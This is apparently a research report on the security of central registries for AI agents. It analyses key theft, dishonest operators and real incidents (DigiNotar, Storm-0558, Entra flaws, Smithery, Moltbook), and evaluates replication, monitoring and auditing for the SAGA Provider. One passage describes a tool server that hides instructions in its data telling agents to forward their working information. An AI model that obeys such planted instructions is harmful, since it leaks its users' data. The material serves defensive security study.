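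A thief who has copied the signing key can forge records without further access to the registry. The registry's own database remains correct, its logs may contain no sign of the theft, and the shop finds the right entry whenever it looks. The thief must still get the forged record to Alice's agent, for instance by intercepting its connection or running a false copy of the registry. *PCM* says of a stolen key, "Whoever holds a pinned log key is that log's signer to the receiver." A pinned key is one that the receiver has stored as its trust anchor. In the current version of PCM, one key signs agents' messages, their permissions and snapshots of the activity log, so a single leak lets a thief forge all three. The signing service normally limits new permissions to 24 hours, but the thief can ignore that limit because receivers cannot tell how long a permission was supposed to last.

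Repair is also harder after a key theft. Once a receiver learns of the leak, it must remove the key, which invalidates every honest message signed with it. It must also treat everything it has accepted since the leak as unverified. One participant in the discussion of *PEP 458* objected that the proposal offered no way to recover from a compromised root key.

A dishonest operator controls the database, the key, and the procedures meant to catch abuse. It can approve false applicants, ignore complaints, and give honest answers to anyone who seems to be checking up on it. In Kent and Ma's system, the authority above an address holder can take all six of the harmful actions. It reissues the holder's certificate with a different public key whose private key it has, then signs any records it wants in the holder's place, and software that checks those records will accept them. Kent and Ma also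 include an operator acting under a court order, whose changes can look just like a mistake or an outside attack. An operator will try to correct a mistake, but a legally compelled change will probably last.

In a fourth situation, often confused with these three, the registry is honest and its database and keys are safe, but it lists an agent that turns out to be malicious. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a popular tool server that many unrelated agents use, perhaps for market data or translation. The server keeps returning the expected data but starts to hide instructions in it, such as a request to forward the agent's working information to some address. Agents that summarise the response may pass the instructions on to colleagues and business partners.

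The identity system still works in this case. Each agent is connected to exactly the server it asked for, and a signature on the server's responses would be genuine. The registry can help by vetting newcomers and removing bad ones quickly, but no registry can guarantee future behaviour. Syros and colleagues tested this kind of threat with eight types of malicious agent and an honest Provider. The system blocked seven. The eighth held a valid access token, so the victim's agent accepted it until the token expired or reached its request limit. This weakness is not specific to central registries, since a decentralised one would have listed the same agent.

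### What an agent can still rely on

Alice is much safer if her agent has dealt with the shop before and kept its key. If the registry then supplies *pk*<sub>M</sub>, the agent sees that the key has changed and can ask for a statement about the new key signed with the old one. The real shop can produce this statement unless it has lost the old key, but Mallory can't. Kent and Ma also mention that in a legitimate change of keys, the old and new certificates coexist for a while, so a sudden replacement is suspicious.

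This works only if the agent keeps the stored key as its own record, not as a temporary copy of the registry's answer. An agent that uses the Agent Name Service's default caching period of 300 seconds will replace a good key with a false one within five minutes. A longer period would protect the agent from a registry that has just become dishonest or compromised, but the agent would also go on accepting a key that the shop had revoked, so no caching period solves both problems.

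Records signed by the owner offer a second defence. In SAGA, an owner signs each agent's name, address and public keys before sending them to the Provider. Other agents check this signature using the owner's certificate, issued by an outside certificate authority. A dishonest Provider therefore can't change the chair shop's address without help from that authority. This is probably why none of the six attack categories Laws and colleagues describe involves swapping a registered agent's key. However, the version Syros and colleagues built and tested has its certificate authority inside the Provider. Anyone who controls all of that Provider could issue a new certificate in the shop owner's name and sign a false record to match.

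*PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) proposed owner signatures for Python packages too. According to a summary relayed in *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI* (Diaz, 2015), developers who sign their projects protect their users even if PyPI is compromised, because users' software trusts the developers' keys over those on PyPI's server. Projects whose developers don't sign don't get this protection. PyPI's administrators would also keep offline keys for recovery, so some central authority would remain, though attackers would find it much harder to reach than a web server.

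Existing sessions survive as well. SAGA's Provider introduces two agents, which then communicate directly. The receiving agent issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and the other agent can use it without contacting the Provider. The Provider cannot decrypt this token because it stores only the public halves of the keys that protect it. If the Provider becomes malicious at noon, a conversation that began at 11:55 can continue safely until its token runs out. The drawback is that an agent whose owner revoked it at 11:56 can also keep using its token until it runs out.

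The chair shop's private key is safe in all six failures, provided that the shop generated it and never gave the registry a copy. *OpenAgenet* (2026) requires that restoring a compromised root platform not change the private keys owners use to control their agents. The shop can then return to a repaired registry with the same key, and customers who stored the matching public key will notice no difference.

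### Two objections

One reply is that every system has a root of trust, so depending on one is not a defect. The software company Red Hat makes the first half of this point in a piece on hardware security, and adds that people who know what their roots are will know what to replace when trust is lost. The reply is reasonable, because without a registry Alice's agent would fall back on the web's certificate authorities. A browser accepts many of them, and most can sign a certificate for any name on the web. Fewer organisations might be able to deceive an agent that accepted only one well-run registry.

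The objection does show that a central registry isn't a flaw merely because other parts rely on it. But one system with a root of trust can still be much harder to attack than another. Mallory has to corrupt two organisations if the shop's address and key come from separate sources, but only one if a single registry supplies both. Alice can follow Red Hat's advice only if her agent's software can install a new trust anchor and somebody tells her that she needs one.

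A second objection is that a registry used only for discovery can do little harm. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) describes a directory spread over many computers, in which separate authorities sign statements about what each agent may do. An attacker who manipulates the directory can hide legitimate agents but cannot get unauthorised ones accepted, because the forged statements fail verification. However, an attacker who steals an authority's signing key can create any agents they like under that authority. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) similarly relies on the registry to store records and keep them available, and on publishers' signatures and digests (short fingerprints computed from the content) to protect their integrity. A corrupt registry can't forge a signed record without the publisher's key. Unsigned records have weaker protection, because a client can detect a forgery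 only by comparing the digest with one it saved earlier.

This objection holds when Alice has already chosen the shop. It is much weaker when she asks her agent to find someone who sells chairs, because the directory controls which shops the agent sees. Suppose twenty honest shops have suitable chairs and the best price is €2,800. A dishonest directory shows only three shops, all owned by a friend of its operator and all charging €3,200. Alice's agent verifies the seller's key correctly, buys from the shop it selected, and overpays by €400. If that shop is a fraud and never delivers, she loses the whole amount. Signatures can prove that a search result is authentic, but not that the list is complete or fairly ordered.

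### How far "undermines" is justified

The registry is the root of trust for key binding when an agent meets a stranger and has no other source of keys. The agent's only protection against impostors is then the honesty and competence of whoever runs the registry. Of the registry's jobs, this is the one where the quality of the cryptography matters least, because an attacker can impersonate the stranger without breaking it. If the agent has a stored key or an independent certificate, "root of trust" is too strong a term, because the agent may detect a false key from the registry.

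Whether limits on permissions still hold depends on who enforces them. Both *PCM* and *CONTINUITY* (2026), a scheme for carrying security rules from one part of an agent system to the next, require that a permission may only shrink as one agent passes it to another (monotonicity). In PCM the receiver checks this for itself. To imitate a faulty signing service, *PCM* tested 11 altered permissions signed with the genuine key, and the receiver rejected all 11. But a thief with that key could issue a new permission as broad as they liked. As *CONTINUITY* puts it, "Monotonicity cannot secure an attacker-chosen origin." Limits enforced outside the registry still hold. If Alice's bank caps her agent's spending at €3,200, a corrupt registry cannot raise the cap. In the company tool registry of Narajala and colleagues, the registry's administrator also sets the policies, so a corrupt registry could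 raise such a cap.

A registry that withholds revocations undermines security only until the affected credentials expire. If the shop's stolen certificate has five minutes left, hiding its revocation gives the thief five minutes, but if it has a year left, the thief may have a year. This limit assumes that someone other than the registry renews certificates, but in the Agent Name Service the registry renews them.

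If the registry can't be trusted to decide which agents to admit, this undermines accountability and systems that count votes or ratings, but not Alice's dealings with a shop whose key she already has. False naming does the least damage, as long as Alice gets the shop's key from somewhere else, because a false address then only makes her order for chairs fail with an error.

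## How have central trust authorities failed in practice?

The best-documented failures come from web certificates and company login systems. Two more come from new services built for AI agents. In two of the five cases below, attackers read other people's email. In the other three, researchers seem to have found the weakness before any criminal did. None of the five involved an agent registry giving out a false key, but in 2011 a certificate authority did the equivalent for Google's websites.

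### False certificates for Google

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root key browsers accepted. The Dutch government also used it for some official certificates. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* summarises the final investigation by the security company Fox-IT, which found that an intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network on 1 July. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that the attack produced 531 false certificates, including one for addresses ending in google.com.

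This was the false binding from Alice's example. When somebody in Iran opened Gmail, an attacker with control of the network could answer in Google's place and present the false certificate. The certificate passed the browser's checks, so the browser showed a secure connection. This worked even though Google did not use DigiNotar, because browsers let DigiNotar vouch for any name on the web. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the eavesdropping on email and browsing lasted almost two months. It may have affected up to 300,000 people.

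DigiNotar's staff knew something was wrong well before the public did. l33tdawg (2011), in *Operation Black Tulip*, says they noticed the incident on 19 June, while International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* gives 19 July. The dates may refer to two separate alarms. Even if staff first noticed on the later date, DigiNotar had almost six weeks to warn people, and ENISA criticises it for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

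Google's Chrome browser exposed the false certificate because it had a built-in list of the keys accepted for Google's own sites, and DigiNotar's was not on it. A user in Iran saw the resulting warning and reported it. The certificate became public knowledge on the evening of 29 August, 73 days after the break-in, according to Fox-IT's interim *Operation Black Tulip Report* (2011). DigiNotar revoked it that evening.

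After the intrusion at DigiNotar, revoking one certificate was not enough. The log files that would have shown what the intruder signed were incomplete, and nobody can revoke a certificate they don't know about. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates. Its honest customers had to replace theirs too, and the company went bankrupt.

### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

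In 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators associate with China, read email at 22 organisations without stealing anyone's password. The breach affected more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*.

When somebody logs in to Microsoft's email service, they receive a token, a signed statement of who they are. The service accepts the token if the signature matches one of Microsoft's keys. Storm-0558 had obtained a private signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so the group could make tokens for people who had never logged in. Microsoft intended this key only for personal accounts, but BTW Media explains that a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens made it work for organisations' accounts too. The attackers needed both the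 key and the flaw to reach government mailboxes.

The intruders first got into mailboxes in May 2023, though Duo reports that the operation may have started as early as 2021. The US State Department detected them on 15 June and told Microsoft, according to Global Relay's *CSRB says Microsoft security culture ‘inadequate’ after US government systems breached*. Department staff had detailed logs of who was opening messages, and some of the activity looked suspicious. Customers without such logs would have been much less likely to notice the intrusion. Checking the signatures again would not have exposed the forged tokens, because the signatures were valid.

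Microsoft blocked the attack by changing its own servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, later investigated the attack and judged the company's security culture inadequate.

### A flaw that reached almost every Entra customer

Microsoft's Entra directory gives each customer a separate area called a tenant. An administrator in one tenant should have no power in another. In July 2025, security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that a token he requested in his own test tenant let him act as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in any other tenant. Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all* that an attacker could have taken over existing identities, created new ones and granted them any permission.

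An older part of Microsoft's system accepted valid tokens where it should have rejected them, although no key had been stolen and no administrator was dishonest. In agent-registry terms, this flaw compromised key binding, admission and permission together.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, the day he found it. Microsoft deployed a fix within three days and added further protection on 6 August, according to The Stack. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. It is unclear how long the flaw had existed, but Practical 365 notes that it went undetected throughout the Secure Future Initiative, Microsoft's campaign to improve its security.

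ITPro's *A terrifying Microsoft flaw* says nobody appears to have exploited the flaw, but SecurityWeek reports that an intruder could have broken in without leaving a trace. Customers could not examine Microsoft's internal records, so they had to rely on the company's account of what had happened.

In August 2026, Microsoft's notice about a different Entra flaw, also with a severity score of 10, first said that attackers had exploited it. Microsoft changed the answer to "No" after a reporter asked about it, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches Severe Entra ID Flaw* (2026). The correction is probably right, and Microsoft's own engineer had found the flaw, but outsiders had no independent way to tell which version was true.

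Attackers did exploit a flaw in a related service, Entra Connect Health, which monitors companies' identity systems. Faisal's (2026) *Microsoft Confirms Entra Connect Health Flaw Exposed Admin Emails and Tenant Data* relies on a customer notice posted on Reddit. According to the notice, Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026, found it 109 days later and fixed it on 19 November. The attackers could read administrators' email addresses and some details about each tenant, but could not change anything. They could not impersonate anyone with this information alone, but Okunytė (2026) warns in *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* that it makes phishing easier.

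### Two services built for agents

Smithery lists MCP servers and also runs many of them for their developers. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that a configuration mistake exposed files on Smithery's infrastructure. Through those files, they found an administrator's credential with far more access than necessary. The credential would have let them control more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers, and collect the passwords and keys that customers had given those applications.

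SC Media reports that GitGuardian told Smithery about the mistake on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential and fixed the mistake by 15 June, and there is no sign that anyone else had found it.

Smithery's listing could have stayed correct throughout such an attack. If the chair shop ran its sales tool on a similar service and Mallory attacked it this way, Alice's agent would still find the right name, address and key, but Mallory would control the program at that address. If the shop had stored its private key there, Mallory could also sign messages as the shop. A registry that hosts agents or tools therefore puts at risk private keys that it would not hold if it only published records.

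Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, failed in a simpler way. When an owner registered an agent, the site issued an API key, a secret string that the agent used like a password, but it stored these keys in a misconfigured database. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, the security company that reported the problem, anyone could read and change all of the site's data, including keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages.

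An attacker could therefore have posted as any agent on the site. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the example of using a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. Moltbook launched on 28 January 2026, the researchers found the exposed database three days later, and the site had closed it by 1 February.

If Moltbook had stored public keys instead of passwords, reading the database would not have let anyone impersonate an agent. But attackers could also change the database, so they could have replaced an agent's public key with their own. Protecting against that requires a check outside the database, such as the owner-signed records in SAGA.

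Moltbook also failed to limit how many identities each party gets, the one job for which Douceur wanted a central authority. Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each on average. The site could not tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script, a Wiz researcher wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026).

Marketplaces for agents' tools also often have weak admission checks. Ox Security, a security company, studied 15,465 listed MCP servers and found that the marketplaces did not vet them, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some servers used expired domains, which a stranger could buy to receive requests meant for the previous owner. In *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Underhill (2026) reports a related problem at ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, where people could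 claim names that others would associate with someone else. In these cases nobody had to compromise the registry, because it had not checked who was entitled to a name.

### How long the failures lasted and who found them

| Case | What failed | Who was exposed | Time before discovery | Who exposed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | An intruder used the authority to issue false certificates | Up to 300,000 people | 73 days from break-in to publicity | A user in Iran, helped by Chrome | Browsers dropped the authority |
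| Storm-0558, 2023 | Stolen signing key and faulty validation | 22 organisations and over 500 people | Weeks after the first known mailbox access | US State Department | Microsoft changed its servers |
| CVE-2025-55241, 2025 | Faulty validation | Potentially almost every Entra tenant | Unknown | An independent researcher | First fix within three days |
| Smithery, 2025 | Exposed administrator credential | Over 3,000 hosted applications | Unknown | GitGuardian | Two days |
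| Moltbook, 2026 | Exposed database | 1.5 million agents | Three days after launch | Wiz | About one day |

The exposure figures for DigiNotar and Storm-0558 count people whose communications attackers read or may have read, while the other figures count people and agents that an attacker could have reached. The Entra flaw had the widest reach but has no known victims, whereas DigiNotar's 531 certificates may have harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

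Outsiders exposed all five of these failures, so relying on the operator alone would have been a poor plan in each case. DigiNotar had noticed its intruder but kept quiet, and in the other four cases the operator learned of the problem from somebody else. Operators may find their own mistakes more often than these cases suggest, because many companies never publish weaknesses they have found and fixed themselves.

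The repair depended heavily on the type of failure. Microsoft could correct its faulty validation on its own servers, which protected every customer without any action on their part. This is an advantage of central control, because if thousands of companies had each run their own copy of the software, some would probably still not have updated it months later. DigiNotar's case was harder because browsers all over the world stored the trust anchor, and their makers had to send out updates to remove it.

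A stolen key or exposed password also has to be replaced after the original weakness is fixed. Smithery had to replace its credential as well as correct its configuration, and its customers could not be certain that their own secrets were safe without replacing them too. In the Entra case there was no stolen secret to replace, but an attacker who had created an administrator account before the fix could have kept using it afterwards.

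### What carries over to agents

Some of these risks already apply to agents, because companies use the same directories for them as for staff. Microsoft now gives every new agent built in Copilot Studio an identity in Entra, and customers cannot opt out, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*. A flaw like Mollema's would therefore probably expose agents as well as people. Bertram (2026), in *Entra Agent IDs*, notes that power is also concentrated in blueprints, the shared templates on which Microsoft bases agent identities, because a credential for one blueprint can reach every tenant that trusts it.

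Agents can also do more damage before anyone reacts. At 34 seconds a task, the slowest pace in the tests by Laws and colleagues, one agent working without a break could finish about 5,000 tasks in the two days Smithery took to make its repair. If each task involved a payment or a confidential file, even a quick repair would come late. Speed makes little difference to Alice, who buys chairs once. She loses her €3,200 on the first payment, so spending caps matter more than fast detection for an agent like hers.

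Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI system to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations. Smithery was lucky that researchers found its exposed credential before attackers did, but operators can rely less on such luck when software searches for exposed secrets continuously.

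The DigiNotar case gives only limited support to the idea that agents are more vulnerable because no person is watching. Most of the people whose browsers accepted the false certificate saw the usual sign of a secure connection and a working Gmail page. Chrome detected the fraud by comparing the key with a stored list, and an agent can make the same comparison. An agent might even respond better, since people often click past warnings. The Iranian user's contribution was to report the problem to somebody who could investigate. Alice's agent would need an equivalent, such as a rule to stop the payment and alert her when a supplier's key changes unexpectedly.

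The State Department's discovery is harder to reproduce. Its analysts knew how their colleagues normally used email and recognised activity that did not fit. An agent's owner can keep equally detailed logs, but somebody has to know what normal activity looks like, which is difficult when the agent regularly deals with new suppliers. Human attention can also fail. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) reports a demonstration by the security company Proofpoint in which an attacker needed only one person's consent to start an attack that abused the approval process for an Entra agent and created new identities in the victim's cloud.

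Removing a bad authority may be harder for agents than it was for browsers. A few browser makers could drop DigiNotar and send the change to most of the world's users. Agents have no equivalent group. Their developers use many frameworks, A2A has no standard registry, and each company may have configured a different trust anchor. If the registry that Alice's agent relies on were compromised, other customers might remove its key within hours while her agent kept accepting it because nobody had told her.

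## Can replication, monitoring or auditing protect agents from their own registry?

A registry's owner can guard against compromise by running several copies of the registry and accepting only answers on which enough copies agree. The owner can also compare the registry's logs with its database, or have users send requests whose correct answers they already know. Laws and colleagues tried all of these on SAGA's central Provider. Replication gave the strongest protection in theory but cut throughput to about 1% of SAGA's. The lighter checks add little overhead, but they detect an attack only after it has begun.

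### How SAGA connects two agents

Suppose Alice and the chair shop both use SAGA. In the protocol that Syros and colleagues designed, their agents would meet like this:

1. The shop's owner registers as a user with an email address and a password, and gets a certificate for a signing key from an outside certificate authority. The Provider confirms the owner's identity through a separate login service, then stores the certificate and a digest of the password.
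2. The owner registers the shop's sales agent. This involves generating a key for encrypted connections, a long-term key for access control, and a batch of one-time keys. The owner signs the public keys and the agent's address, and sends them to the Provider with a contact policy. The Provider verifies the signatures, stores the record and returns its own signature on it.
3. Alice's agent asks the Provider for permission to contact the sales agent. If the policy allows this, the Provider sends the address, the public keys and a single one-time key, and deducts one from the allowance of Alice's agent.
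4. Alice's agent verifies the owner's signatures and connects directly to the sales agent. It presents the one-time key, along with the Provider's signature on its own registration.
5. The two agents compute a shared secret. The sales agent uses the secret to encrypt an access token, which Alice's agent attaches to every later request.

The shared secret comes from Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Let *p* be a large prime and *g* a public number. Alice's agent has a private access key *x* and a public access key *X* = *g*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *p*. The sales agent has a one-time private key *o* and a one-time public key *O* = *g*<sup>*o*</sup> mod *p*. Alice's agent raises *O* to the power *x*, the sales agent raises *X* to the power *o*, and both get *g*<sup>*xo*</sup> mod *p*. Someone who knows only *X* and *O* cannot feasibly compute this number.

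The token holds a random number, the times of issue and expiry, a maximum number of requests, and *X*. Including *X* lets the sales agent reject the token if a different agent presents it.

A contact policy is a list of patterns, each with a budget of one-time keys. In one example, a policy gives 25 keys to any agent at company.com, 10 to any calendar agent there, and 15 to Alice's calendar agent by name. Alice's calendar agent matches all three patterns and gets 15 keys, because the most specific rule applies. If each key yields a token that allows 10 requests, the agent can send 150 requests before the policy's owner has to grant more. An owner can block an agent by setting its budget to −1.

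The Provider takes no part in the conversation that follows. If each token allows *Q* requests, an agent that sends *m* requests has to contact the Provider ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉ times, so an agent sending 100 requests with a limit of 10 per token contacts it ten times. A higher limit saves time but lets a compromised agent do more before anyone cuts it off.

SAGA's guarantees depend on the Provider following these steps, though it may try to learn from the traffic it sees. In their conference slides, Syros and colleagues report formal proofs that agents authenticate one another and that their messages stay secret. The attacker in those proofs can intercept any message on the network and inject its own, but does not control the Provider.

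*MAGIQ* (Avizeh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a later design that two of SAGA's designers worked on, also relies on an honest Provider. It adds protection against quantum computers and stricter limits on how many messages an agent may send. An agent starts from a secret number *s*<sub>0</sub> and repeatedly applies a one-way function *H*, so that *s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>). Its owner signs the last value, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, and each message uses up one earlier value, which the receiver checks by applying *H*. The agent runs out of values after *n* messages, so the receiver can enforce the limit without relying on the Provider. But the Provider still enforces the lists of permitted contacts, and the security proof assumes that it does so honestly.

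### What Laws and colleagues did to the Provider

Laws and colleagues divided the Provider into a database and a controller, which runs the protocol and makes access decisions. Syros and colleagues had suggested copying each part onto several machines with Raft, a standard method for surviving crashes. Raft needs 2*f*+1 machines to survive *f* crashes. The published SAGA code did not include this replication, so Laws and colleagues built it.

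The attacker in this threat model controls up to *f* replicas of each part, including the leader that the other replicas copy. With three replicas, *f* is one. The attacker is therefore an intruder or a rogue employee with access to some machines, and most replicas remain uncompromised.

The 16 attacks described all succeeded. Eight mainly violated integrity, meaning the Provider's records or decisions were wrong. Six violated availability and two violated confidentiality.

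| Result of the attack | Number of attacks | Main property lost |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate user cannot join | 2 | Availability |
| A user joins without an identity check | 1 | Integrity, and with it accountability |
| Private data leaks | 2 | Confidentiality |
| Owners lose control of their own agents | 2 | Integrity |
| Forbidden contact becomes possible | 4 | Integrity |
| Permitted contact becomes unreliable or impossible | 5 | Availability in four cases, integrity in one |

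Nine of the attacks started in the controller and seven in the database, so protecting only the database would leave most of them possible. Owners' signatures still normally protect agents' keys, but the attacks defeated most of what SAGA adds to ordinary web security, including contact policies, revocation and the link between an agent and a real person.

These experiments show how much damage a compromised Provider could do, but not how likely a compromise is. Laws and colleagues chose the attacks and gave themselves control of the components. For the database attacks, they placed a program in front of a working database to alter its traffic, instead of breaking into it.

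### Why false answers need more replicas than crashes

Spreading a registry over many machines does not protect it if those machines trust one another. Raft fails when a replica gives false answers, because it assumes that a replica either works correctly or stops. Laws and colleagues also criticize AGNTCY's peer-to-peer directory for relying on machines that trust one another. The strongest fix they propose replaces Raft with Byzantine replication, which still works when some replicas give false answers.

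Let *n* be the number of replicas and *f* the number that may be faulty. The faulty replicas might never reply, so an agent must be able to decide after *n* − *f* answers.

If up to *f* of the *n* replicas can fail, and only by crashing, no answer is fabricated, though some may be out of date. Any two groups of *n* − *f* replicas must share at least one member, so that a reader always reaches a replica that recorded the latest change. This requires 2(*n* − *f*) > *n*, or *n* > 2*f*, so the registry needs at least 2*f*+1 replicas.

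*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why a system needs at least 3*f*+1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty ones that may give false answers. With *n* replicas in total, the system must be able to act on *n* − *f* replies, because the faulty replicas may not respond. But the *f* replicas that did not reply might be honest but slow, in which case all *f* faulty ones are among those that did. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest answers must still outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

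Suppose one replica may be faulty and Alice's agent asks whether the shop has revoked its sales agent. With three replicas, the agent must be ready to decide after two answers, because the faulty replica may never reply. If one answer is "yes" and the other "no", the agent cannot tell which is true. With four replicas, it can wait for three answers, of which at least two are honest. The same threshold appears in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which gave this kind of fault its name. The paper proves that generals who exchange only oral messages can agree on a plan if and only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal.

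The replicas also have to process changes in the same order. In Castro and Liskov's system, one replica, the primary, proposes a position for each request. The others exchange two rounds of messages to confirm that enough of them received the same proposal, so a compromised primary cannot get one honest replica to record a revocation while another records a different request in its place. The replicas then carry out the request and reply to the client, which accepts a result once *f*+1 of them have sent it. Since at most *f* replicas are faulty, at least one of those replies comes from an honest replica.

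Replication protects agents only if the replicas fail independently. Castro and Liskov recommend that each replica run different software on a different operating system, with a different root password and a different administrator. Copies of the same program have the same bugs, so four replicas running the code behind the Entra flaw Mollema found would have agreed on the wrong answer.

Four replicas also give little protection against a dishonest operator who controls all of them. The operator could change the shop's record on every machine, and the replicas would still agree. A court order to the company would have the same effect. To protect Alice from the operator, the replicas would have to belong to separate organisations, and any group of organisations likely to conspire would have to control no more than *f* replicas. Her agent would also need to know each organisation's key and count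 their signed replies. If the replicas shared a signing key instead, a thief could steal it from whichever machine was easiest to break into.

### Checking the Provider's work

Monitoring leaves the Provider on ordinary crash-tolerant replicas and adds a separate program that checks its work. The program, which the cloud company could run, reads two records: every request and response that passes between the Provider and its users, and the contents of the database. It keeps its own model of what the database should contain and compares the two in order. It looks for three kinds of discrepancy:

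- a request that the Provider reported as successful, but which did not produce exactly the right change in the database;
- a change in the database that no user requested;
- a decision to allow or refuse contact that does not follow from the policy and the remaining budget.

Suppose the shop asks the Provider to revoke its sales agent, and the Provider reports success without doing anything. The monitor detects the request and the reply, then waits for the matching change. If none arrives within a set time *W*, it raises an alarm. If *W* is too short, slow changes will trigger false alarms. Laws and colleagues chose 100 milliseconds, which almost eliminates false alarms when the controller is on the US east coast and the database is on the west coast.

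In a test against a controller that tampered with a random 30% of requests, the monitor detected every attack after a short delay. A monitor that also records traffic between the controller and the database can show which of the two is at fault. The operator can then reinstall that component from a trusted copy while users pause their agents.

The monitor becomes a new root of trust. It must see all the traffic, and the attacker must not be able to alter its records. It also relies on a majority of the replicas of each part of the Provider having logs that agree. If the company that runs the Provider also runs the monitor, a dishonest manager could switch off the alarms. Alice gains more if a separate cloud company runs the monitor, because the two companies would then have to conspire to disable the alarms.

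The monitor may also miss false admissions. It checks that a new user's record matches the registration request, but the published procedure has no step to confirm that the identity service approved the person. Laws and colleagues left attacks on identity checks out of this experiment, so the perfect detection rate does not cover them.

An attacker who has copied the Provider's signing key could also evade the monitor by sending forged statements directly to a victim, because those statements never pass through the Provider.

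### How long does an audit take to catch an attack?

Auditing needs no access to the Provider's machines. Users send it test requests whose correct outcome they already know. Laws and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Try to register a user with invalid credentials, which the Provider should refuse.
2. Register an agent, revoke it, and try to reach it.
3. Register two agents whose policies forbid contact, and see whether the Provider connects them.
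4. Register two agents whose policies allow contact, and see whether the Provider connects them.

The time to detection depends on four quantities. Let *d* be the time between audit cycles, *m* the number of checks in each cycle, *a* the probability that the Provider misbehaves on any one check, and *q* the probability that a check detects misbehaviour when it happens. A single check then catches the Provider with probability *aq*.

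If the checks are independent, all *m* of them miss with probability (1 − *aq*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The probability of at least one detection in a cycle is therefore

*s* = 1 − (1 − *aq*)<sup>*m*</sup>.

The number of cycles until the first detection follows a geometric distribution, like the number of throws needed to roll a six, and its average is 1/*s*. Multiplying by the length of a cycle gives the expected time to detection:

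*d* / (1 − (1 − *aq*)<sup>*m*</sup>).

With 15-second cycles, four checks and *q* = 1, a Provider that misbehaves 30% of the time has *s* = 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.76, so an audit should catch it in about 20 seconds. If it misbehaves only 1% of the time, *s* falls to 0.039 and the expected time rises to about 6.3 minutes. If it misbehaves 0.1% of the time, the expected time is about an hour.

In the experiment, the Provider misbehaved 30% of the time, but there were no attacks on identity checks, so only three of the four checks could detect anything. The expected time was therefore closer to 23 seconds. Laws and colleagues predicted 3.6 detections in a minute, and the results matched.

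An attacker who misbehaves less often takes longer to catch but does not reach more victims. Suppose a busy Provider handles 100,000 ordinary requests a minute, the lower end of the range Syros and colleagues report for key operations. It would mishandle about 9,900 requests before an audit caught it at *a* = 0.3, and about 6,300 at *a* = 0.01. When *a* is small and *q* = 1, the number is close to *rd*/*m*, where *r* is the rate of ordinary requests, and does not depend on *a*. It grows with the number of ordinary requests the Provider handles for each check, so a large registry needs far more auditing than a small one.

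The formula also assumes that the Provider cannot recognise an auditor. A single user who registered and revoked agents every 15 seconds would be easy to spot, and a dishonest Provider could behave honestly towards that user. Laws and colleagues advise auditors to use ordinary software and network connections, vary their timing, and spread the work among many people. For example, 240 users who each ran one check every 15 minutes would together make the same 16 checks a minute as one auditor on a 15-second cycle. But SAGA allows only one account per verified person, so recruiting that many people could be hard.

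Auditing is also weaker when the checks are not independent. If the Provider misbehaves in short bursts that cover 1% of the time, and the auditor runs all four checks at once, the checks will usually succeed or fail together, so four will detect little more than one. The expected time to detection rises from 381 seconds to about 1,500, or 25 minutes. Spreading the checks evenly over the cycle would help.

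Targeted attacks are a more serious problem. The experiment's malicious controller attacked all users indiscriminately, so the audits were a fair sample of its behaviour. Suppose Mallory blocks only the chair shop's customers. Auditors who test their own agents will never encounter the attack. For them *a* is zero, and the expected time to detection is infinite. The shop could ask a friend to look up its agent from another account, or use a public log to check that everyone sees the same record. A monitor with a complete view of the traffic would avoid this problem because it checks every request, not just a sample.

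### What protection costs

Laws and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that divides users and agents among separate Providers, called shards. Agents with sensitive work go on a shard with Byzantine replication, and the others go on shards with monitoring. A compromised shard exposes only its own part of the registry, which is about a tenth of the records if there are ten equal shards.

The table below compares the options. The delay is the time the Provider adds when two agents first make contact. Each task time is this delay plus the time the language models and the network took.

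| Arrangement | Throughput compared with SAGA | Delay from the Provider | Scheduling a meeting | Writing a blog post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 100% | 0.323 s | 9.2 s | 35.5 s |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Under 0.34 s | 9.2 s | 35.5 s |
| Auditing | About 85% | Under 0.34 s | 9.2 s | 35.5 s |
| Byzantine replication | About 1% | 2.452 s | 11.4 s | 37.6 s |
| Hybrid with one Byzantine shard in ten | Depends on the mix | 0.632 s on average | 9.5 s | 35.8 s |

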